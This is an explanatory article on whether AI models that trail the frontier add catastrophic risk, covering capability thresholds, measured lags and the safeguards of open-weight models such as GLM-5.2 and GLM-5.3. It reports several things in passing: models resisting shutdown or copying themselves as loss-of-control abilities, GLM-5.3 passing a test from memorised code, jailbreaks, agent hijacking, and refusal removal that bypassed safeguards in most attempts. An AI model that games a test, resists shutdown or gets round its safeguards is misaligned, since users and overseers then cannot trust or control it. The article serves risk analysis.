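# Whether AI models that trail the frontier matter for catastrophic risk

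## What is a follower model, and what is in dispute?

A follower model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that trails the most capable models by some months. People who study AI safety disagree about how much such models matter for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI contributes to thousands of deaths, to economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, or to people losing control of their own future. One side holds that a follower becomes dangerous when it reaches a fixed level of ability, however late. The other side holds that the worst outcomes depend on whoever leads, and that followers change little.

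### Leaders, followers and the lag between them

The frontier leader is the developer, or small group of developers, with the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, belonged to that group in 2026. On 1 September 2026, it announced in a post titled *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new security holes in a wide range of hardened systems and work out attacks on them without a human directing each stage.

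"Frontier" is a relative term, so the models it covers change over time. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) adopted a British government definition of frontier systems as those that match or exceed "the most advanced models", and noted that an earlier version referred to "today's most advanced models". Their examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. A developer whose best model was only that good in 2026 would be far behind.

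A follower is a developer whose best model trails the leader's by months, and the word also covers the model itself. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, was a follower when it released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The best-known follower in Europe is the French company Mistral AI, and followers in the United States include Amazon, which sells access to its Nova models through its own cloud. A weaker model from a leading developer is not a follower. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, is a cheap model for high-volume office work, and according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the company still recommends Astra for the most complex coding. Terra is not a follower because it comes from a leader, and it carries the protections that OpenAI built for Astra.

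The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. OpenAI placed Astra at its top cybersecurity level on 1 September 2026. If a follower's model met the same definition on 1 March 2027, the lag would be six months. A developer's lag can differ between areas, for example short in coding and long in biology.

Followers' models can be open-weight or closed. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.5, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. The developer of a closed model, such as Nova, runs it on its own computers, and users send in requests.

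Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Companies also distil their own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, commits the company to testing distilled models whose abilities rise unexpectedly.

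### How companies define a dangerous level

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator calls for extra safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring or limits on access. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic explains that if a model exceeds a certain ability, stricter safeguards follow. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

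These capability thresholds are stand-ins for risk. American aviation regulators can limit the probability of failures that prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for such a limit to be decisive, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on what a model can do. But a capability threshold leaves out who has access to the model and what protections surround it, and much of the dispute over follower models is about those two factors.

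OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capabilities as those that amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that open new ones. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rules call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the standard.

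Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The CB-1 wording below follows *CB Threat Models*, which summarizes Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The CB-2 wording follows ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which records a change Anthropic made in May 2026.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
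|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat, with suitable equipment and no human |
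| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Automate entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human, or devise and execute new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
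| Anthropic CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish in developing a novel chemical or biological weapon |

Leading models have already crossed some of these thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra, at High in cybersecurity, and Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

A threshold is absolute or relative depending on its point of comparison. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed whatever other companies release. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, Anthropic's policy at the time used a similar 2023 baseline for judging a model before safeguards. These thresholds are absolute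 because they test what a model can do in the world.

Meta instead set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, in the wording METR reproduces. The Frontier Model Forum adds that Meta's comparison includes other companies' frontier models. Suppose two developers release models with identical biology skills nine months apart. Both cross a threshold measured against a 2021 baseline. On Meta's test, the first might cross and the second might not, because the first already offers the same help. A relative threshold like this can therefore exempt a follower model simply because it was released later.

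Few schemes are based only on absolute risk or only on marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what is already available. OpenAI's threshold is absolute, but the company also takes marginal risk into account by reserving the right, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

Models can also be compared with human capability rather than with each other. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* that in late 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on the intelligence of AI systems that would change with human capability. Developers would revise these limits as safety work and cyberdefence improved. A follower that arrived a year late might then face a looser limit than the leader did, because people had become better prepared.

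In this debate, an "absolute" threshold is one that does not depend on what other models can do, but the company that sets it can still change it. The predecessor of CB-2 concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas notes that the company calls the change a clarification. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also redrafting its framework.

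A second-best model can still cross a risk threshold. Help Net Security reported in October 2026 that OpenAI rates GPT-6.1 Terra Critical in cybersecurity, the same level as Astra, although Terra left about half the tasks unsolved on a difficult coding benchmark.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Whether a follower model is dangerous enough to matter depends on how the catastrophe comes about. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for a malicious user and for a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and describes these as two of the main ways its risks could become real. A third route, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, is less prominent in company policies. METR lists the threats that each of the twelve policies covers, and no policy has a separate category for this one.

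Misuse by people requires that someone who wants to do harm can get access to the capability, whether through a public service, a stolen copy or a legal download. The important measure is uplift, which is how much the capability improves that person's chance of success compared with the tools they already had. On the face of it, it doesn't matter whether another laboratory has a better model, because a pathogen made with last year's model would spread just as fast.

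Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Nobody has to intend harm, but the system itself must have the necessary abilities, such as those OpenAI studies under this heading, which are surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. It is unclear how much ability is enough. The threshold may be fixed, or it may depend on the strength of the obstacles the system faces, which could include better AI systems used by the people trying to regain control.

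Of the three, seizure of power depends most on relative capability. A faction, company or government has to outmatch its local opponents, who may also have AI, but it doesn't necessarily need the most capable model. A government with a follower model could still have a large advantage over citizens who have no comparable system, even if a foreign company has something better.

### The two arguments

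The absolute-threshold argument draws its force from the first route, though its supporters can apply it to the others. In its strongest form it concedes that leaders are dangerous too, and that followers never overtake them:

1. For at least some catastrophic harms, the danger depends on the level of capability that a model reaches, whether or not a better model exists.
2. Followers reach that level, some months after the leaders.
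3. When they do, their models are less guarded than the leaders' models, because the developer applies weaker safeguards or because users can remove them.
4. Therefore follower models add catastrophic risk of their own, and making the leaders safe does not remove it.

The argument depends more than it may seem to on the third premise, that followers' models are less well guarded than the leader's. If they were equally well guarded, their arrival would add little opportunity for misuse.

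The leader-only argument, in its strongest form, accepts that followers reach the thresholds and denies that much follows from it:

1. For each of the worst harms, at least one of these holds:
   - (a) causing the harm requires being ahead of everyone else;
   - (b) the leader's more capable systems can contain weaker ones, for instance by finding and closing security flaws before a follower's model can exploit them;
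   - (c) by the time a follower reaches a dangerous level, its model adds nothing to what people can already do with existing models and tools.
2. Where any of these holds, a follower's model does not change the chance of the harm.
3. Therefore the worst risks depend on what the leaders build and how they guard it.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, attributes a related slogan to the company, "you can't do safety from second place", in a list that the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The slogan is about who is in a position to make AI safe, so somebody could accept it and still worry a good deal about the models in second place.

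The first argument needs its premises to hold for only one kind of harm, while the second has to cover all of the worst kinds. A single clear case, in biology for example, would therefore defeat the leader-only view as a general claim, though that view might still be right about seizures of power. Premise 3 of the first argument also conflicts directly with (c) of the second. If the leader's model refuses to help with a weapon and the follower's model helps, the follower has added something even though the underlying ability is old. To keep (c), a defender of the leader-only view has to say that the help was already available elsewhere, perhaps because the leader's safeguards sometimes fail.

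Evidence can help settle most of this dispute. Premise 1 of the absolute-threshold argument can be tested separately for each kind of harm, by asking what follower models can do in cyberattacks, whether they cross the biological danger thresholds, and whether loss of control depends only on the most capable models. Premise 2 depends partly on how long a follower takes to reach a capability the leader already has. Premise 3 depends on whether follower models have weaker safeguards, and whether it holds in the future also depends on whether laws and policies cover followers.

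The question about loss of control is the main test of premise (a) of the leader-only argument. Premise (b) depends on whether defenders can prepare before followers catch up. That also matters for the rival argument, since a level of capability that is dangerous in March may be less dangerous by December if software makers and health authorities have used the time to prepare. Premise (c) depends on marginal risk, which comes up in the question of whether followers change how the leading companies behave. If they do, followers could raise the danger even if the leader-only premises hold, by changing what the leaders choose to build and release.

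## How long does a follower take to reach a capability the leader already has?

The absolute-threshold argument assumes that followers reach a dangerous level some months after the leader. They catch up mainly because training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year and because a follower can learn from the leader's outputs. In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models were three to eight months behind the best closed ones.

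### How cheaper computing spreads a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled the effect of falling costs. Their model links the money a developer spends on computing power for training (*i*), the number of operations that this money buys (*b*), and the performance of the finished model (*p*), for example how accurately it predicts the next word of a text. Hardware (*H*) converts money into operations, and algorithms (*A*) convert operations into performance:

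*b* = *H*(*i*) and *p* = *A*(*b*), so *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the spending needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a developer with a large budget can train a better model than before for the same money.

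The cost of reaching a capability that already exists can fall quickly. Training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of computing operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the number needed for this accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these rates imply that the cost fell about 160-fold in four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

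To connect the two effects to danger, the authors suppose that some capability X appears once performance passes a certain level. They consider a large developer that tries to advance the frontier, a medium-sized one that doesn't, and an individual. At first nobody can afford X. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches X, then the medium-sized one, and finally the individual. By then the large developer's model performs far above the level X requires.

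Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will generally reach dangerous capabilities first, and that the same capabilities will then spread to more and more developers. People who worry mainly about leaders can point out that overseeing a few large spenders addresses the most severe risks, though Pilz and colleagues add "at least for a time", and people who worry about followers can point out that the capabilities keep spreading.

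Large spenders usually reach a capability first, but not always. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the operations used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and similar tools could help with biological weapons. A small developer might therefore build a dangerous specialised model before any large company does. A large company can also train a model with a dangerous capability and not notice the capability until after release.

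The model can predict the lag in months if we also assume that costs fall at a steady rate. At the ImageNet rates, the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every six and a half months. A follower with a quarter of the leader's budget has to wait for two halvings, or about 13 months, and one with a tenth of the budget has to wait about 22 months.

These figures depend on simplifications that Pilz and colleagues later relax. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders have also stopped publishing many of their methods. Both changes lengthen the lag. But a leader that publishes its model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, gives everyone that model's capabilities at once. Someone who stole the parameters would also gain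 those capabilities at once.

Recent followers have caught up faster than the ImageNet rates would suggest. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one-eleventh as many operations as OpenAI. If algorithms had improved only as fast as they did for ImageNet, an elevenfold reduction would have taken more than two and a half years. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and algorithms for language models may have improved much faster than those for images. Distillation may also explain some of the difference.

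### Learning from the leader's outputs

A follower that distils a leader's model doesn't have to wait until computing is cheap enough for it to rediscover everything the leader knows, because the leader has already done part of the work.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on a large scale, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since 2024, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They said the Chinese government was probably aware. The companies allegedly spread their requests across the model developers'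 own services, cloud providers and resellers whose systems hide who is asking.

A token count doesn't show how many months the companies saved. People also disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on select benchmarks. Lebovic replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

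Leaders also have some control over the lag when followers rely on distillation. A follower cannot copy answers from a model that the leader keeps in-house, and it gets little from a model that refuses the relevant questions. It could still catch up through cheaper computing, but probably more slowly.

### Measured lags

To measure a lag, evaluators test a follower's model, find the most recent leading model it matches, and count the months between the two releases. The answer depends on the tests and on what counts as a match. Almost all of this work compares open-weight models with closed ones, so it is weak evidence about closed followers such as Amazon's Nova.

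Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

Epoch AI used a lenient test of whether an open model had caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap equals about seven months of progress.

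Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5), so under the strict test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out. The lag then grew by a day each day until a better open model appeared.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so a lag measured from release dates can leave out months when a leader already had the capability.

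The lag has not fallen steadily. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. With a newer index, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The 2024 estimate used a different method, so it can't be compared directly with the newer figures to tell whether the lag has shrunk.

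The most detailed study in cybersecurity is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

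AISI tested models in two ways. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, from exercises for technical non-experts to problems that require deep expertise, with five attempts at each. The second measured whether a model could carry out a long attack from start to finish, mainly on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the separate tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it came out.

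AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. A model that stalls halfway may lack a particular hacking skill or be unable to keep a long plan going, and the results don't show which. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

The open models were cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of the long attack cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

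Low prices could shorten the lag for someone with a fixed budget, because the same money buys more tokens and models often do better with more of them. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, that rated models by how long human experts need for tasks the models complete in half of their attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, and the task length of leading models had been doubling every 5.7 months too, so at equal token budgets open models could manage tasks about half as long. An attacker might make up some of that difference by paying for more tokens on a cheap model. But more tokens don't always help. In AISI's long attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus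 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) judged that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in general ability, three months more than AISI found on its separate cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Evaluators have measured GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, in several other ways, including a comparison by the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, that uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. The lag for this one model ranges from about three months to nearly seven:

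| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Separate cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| Combined cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Combined general benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

Public benchmarks are one likely cause of the spread in lag estimates. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would make the lag two months at most. On CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was well below even the older Opus 4.6. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, where they scored 75% and 87%.

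### A worked example

Suppose, using invented dates, that a leader's model crosses a biology threshold in January 2027 and the leader's next model crosses a harder one ten months later. Three followers trail the leader by a constant 4, 7 and 12 months.

| Developer | Crosses the first threshold | Crosses the second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | January 2027 (month 0) | November 2027 (month 10) |
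| Follower with a 4-month lag | May 2027 (month 4) | March 2028 (month 14) |
| Follower with a 7-month lag | August 2027 (month 7) | June 2028 (month 17) |
| Follower with a 12-month lag | January 2028 (month 12) | November 2028 (month 22) |

By January 2028, all four developers have models above the first threshold. The slowest follower has not narrowed its lag behind the leader, which passed the second threshold two months earlier, but the follower's model can now do everything that made the leader's model dangerous in January 2027. In general, if the leader crosses a threshold in month *T* and a follower has a constant lag of *L* months, the follower crosses it in month *T* + *L*. A longer lag gives people more time to prepare, but the follower still crosses the threshold.

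A relative threshold that covered only models within three months of the leader would never apply to any of these followers.

The measurement uncertainty therefore matters more for planning than for the argument. If the true lag is seven months rather than four, defenders get three more months.

### When the inference fails

The example assumes that followers repeat the leader's progress, but they might not if the leader makes a jump that they cannot copy. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development, the process of turning a software flaw into a working attack. AISI warned that the four-to-seven-month lag it had found did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

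On one benchmark, ExploitBench, a follower nearly matched the leader's rate of complete exploits in about four months. ExploitBench asks models to build attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In tests by CAISI, Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available milestones, GLM-5.2 captured 21%, and Moonshot's later Kimi K3 captured 32%. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

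That result may overstate how close GLM-5.3 is, because ExploitBench is public and a model may remember some of the code from training. The testing company Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the lag look shorter or longer. In simulated attacks, Irregular compared GLM-5.3's results to a progression in closed models that began with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

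Other jumps could be harder to copy. Pilz and colleagues point out that if one company held most of the high-quality data in a field, falling computing costs would matter less. If a leader crossed a biology threshold by training on private laboratory results, for example, a follower would need to distil those results from the leader's model, steal them or run its own experiments.

A lag can widen because the leader speeds up, in which case the follower may still cross the threshold no later than before. Suppose the leader in the example had crossed the first threshold three months earlier, in October 2026, while the 7-month follower still crossed in August 2027. The lag would be ten months instead of seven, but the follower's model would become dangerous on the same date. A leader could widen the lag this way by using its AI systems to accelerate its research.

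If the lag widens because the follower has slowed down, the follower does reach the threshold later. A follower that starts four months behind and then advances at half the leader's earlier pace needs eight months to get there. It never reaches the threshold only if its progress stops first, for instance because it can no longer get enough chips. Some American advocacy groups want tighter controls on China's imports of advanced chips. The access effect suggests that such controls would have to keep tightening to hold a follower below a fixed level, because better algorithms would let it do more with the chips it had.

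An average can hide a gap in the domain that matters. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored within three percentage points of each other on the three mathematics benchmarks that CAISI used, because both were close to full marks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. An index that gave these tests equal weight would make the models look much closer in cyberattack skills than they are. An average can also overstate a gap. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in cybersecurity, so someone who relied on the general figure would expect the cyber capability about two months too late.

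Even within one domain, the relevant lag depends on how the threshold is worded. A model can reach OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity by automating entire operations. AISI's long attack is closer to that than its separate tasks are, and GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on the long attack, compared with four on the separate tasks. These cyber figures are not a safe guide to the lag in biology, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other capabilities.

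## Do follower models have weaker safeguards?

Most open-weight followers have weaker safeguards than the leading closed models. Closed followers can be as well guarded as the leaders, because a developer that keeps a model on its own computers can run any safeguard that a leader runs. A developer that publishes the weights (the model's parameters) gives up most of that control. The best evidence comes from tests of two Z.ai models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, although Anthropic, a competitor, ran some of the tests.

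### Which safeguards survive the release of weights

A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests. It can also check who a customer is before granting access, use a classifier (a smaller model trained to spot dangerous content) to block a request or an answer, and watch an account over weeks and suspend it. CAISI groups these measures into model-level safeguards, such as trained refusals, and system-level safeguards, such as classifiers.

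Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards built into the model. The user decides whether to add a classifier, and the developer never sees the requests. Z.ai, for example, can screen requests to its own hosted service but not to copies running elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the safeguards that operate while a model is in use as "largely absent" for open-weight models.

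A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but the user can change the parameters that produce them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little expertise or money. They point to thousands of versions of open-weight models with the guardrails deliberately removed, available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Removing the refusals does not necessarily make a model less capable. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that its refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% on one set of harmful requests and 2% on another. The altered model kept broadly similar scientific abilities.

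Closed models can also be jailbroken, which means a user can find an input that gets them to answer requests they would normally refuse. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, for two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But Google and xAI can patch their models for every user at once, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

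The protection most likely to survive a model's release is the lack of a dangerous skill, because the model can't help anyone with that skill until someone trains it in. Researchers have tried to erase risky knowledge after training and to design models that resist modification. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that these techniques either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around, but they think it is too early to dismiss the techniques.

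Developers may also find it hard to teach a model one skill without teaching it a related one. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model also became much better at exploiting them, and improved more than Z.ai had intended.

Licences and hardware costs put some limits on the use of downloaded models. GLM-5.2 came with the permissive MIT licence. For GLM-5.3, IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that Z.ai requires a security review of some companies that host the model for others and have revenue above a set level. It also reports that even compressed versions of GLM-5.3 need substantial hardware. These limits could matter for an amateur or a large hosting company with a reputation to protect, but they would do much less to stop a criminal group that ignores licences and can rent computers.

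### Two tests of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its abilities. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with no system-level safeguards, as a private user would. For comparison, it tested the publicly available versions of American models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their system-level safeguards on.

For the main cyber test, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with attacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and scored the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

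GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when CAISI gave it tasks to carry out, and never refused. The 10 tasks came from ExploitBench, the benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the model had up to 300 turns on each to build an exploit with software tools. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request isn't openly malicious. Security researchers also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, so the task alone doesn't show who is asking or why.

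GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, without checking whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore some evidence about the safeguards, but little evidence of how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

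GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for somebody else. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American models. Resistance to hijacking protects the model's user from outsiders but does not stop a user who intends harm.

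GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks in tests published by the safety nonprofit SaferAI in August 2026, The Next Web reported. Dual-use tasks can serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

Most of the difference between the two accounts probably comes from the tasks. GLM-5.2 refused CAISI's cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but SaferAI's tasks seem closer to those in ExploitBench, on which CAISI also recorded no refusals. In biology, the measures also differed, since CAISI counted fully compliant answers and SaferAI counted refusals. A vague or partial answer would lower CAISI's figure without counting as a refusal in SaferAI's.

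The evaluators also accessed the model differently. SaferAI used the public interface, while CAISI ran downloaded weights and warned that its results might not match those from a hosted service, especially on safeguards. A hosted service can add screening that downloaded weights lack. Any such screening should have led to more refusals in SaferAI's tests than in CAISI's, but SaferAI saw fewer.

The tasks without a stated malicious purpose are more informative about misuse, since a competent attacker has no reason to reveal one. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only what they can achieve by writing prompts. It did not test any copy with the refusals removed.

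### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 but was more careful with the next model. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would get access during that time, in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen list the defences Z.ai added, which included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. A frontier developer would use similar defences for a closed model.

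Holding back the weights gave Z.ai time to test and harden the model, and gave its partners a short period before attackers could download it. But the screening and monitoring could not apply to downloaded copies once Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later. The company had already acknowledged on X that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws, and have set no end date for that requirement.

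The hold also didn't cover the whole GLM-5.3 family. Before the main model's weights came out, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai had released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under an MIT licence.

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of the finished GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 did refuse a direct malicious request, as GLM-5.2 mostly had in CAISI's test.

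Anthropic sells a rival product and chose the tests, so these percentages need independent confirmation. The 100% came from a modified copy, and outsiders can't modify Claude in the same way because they don't have its weights. That figure shows the effect of releasing weights, and would probably be similar for a Claude model if Anthropic released its weights. The 64% came from an unmodified GLM-5.3, so it also reflects weak refusal training.

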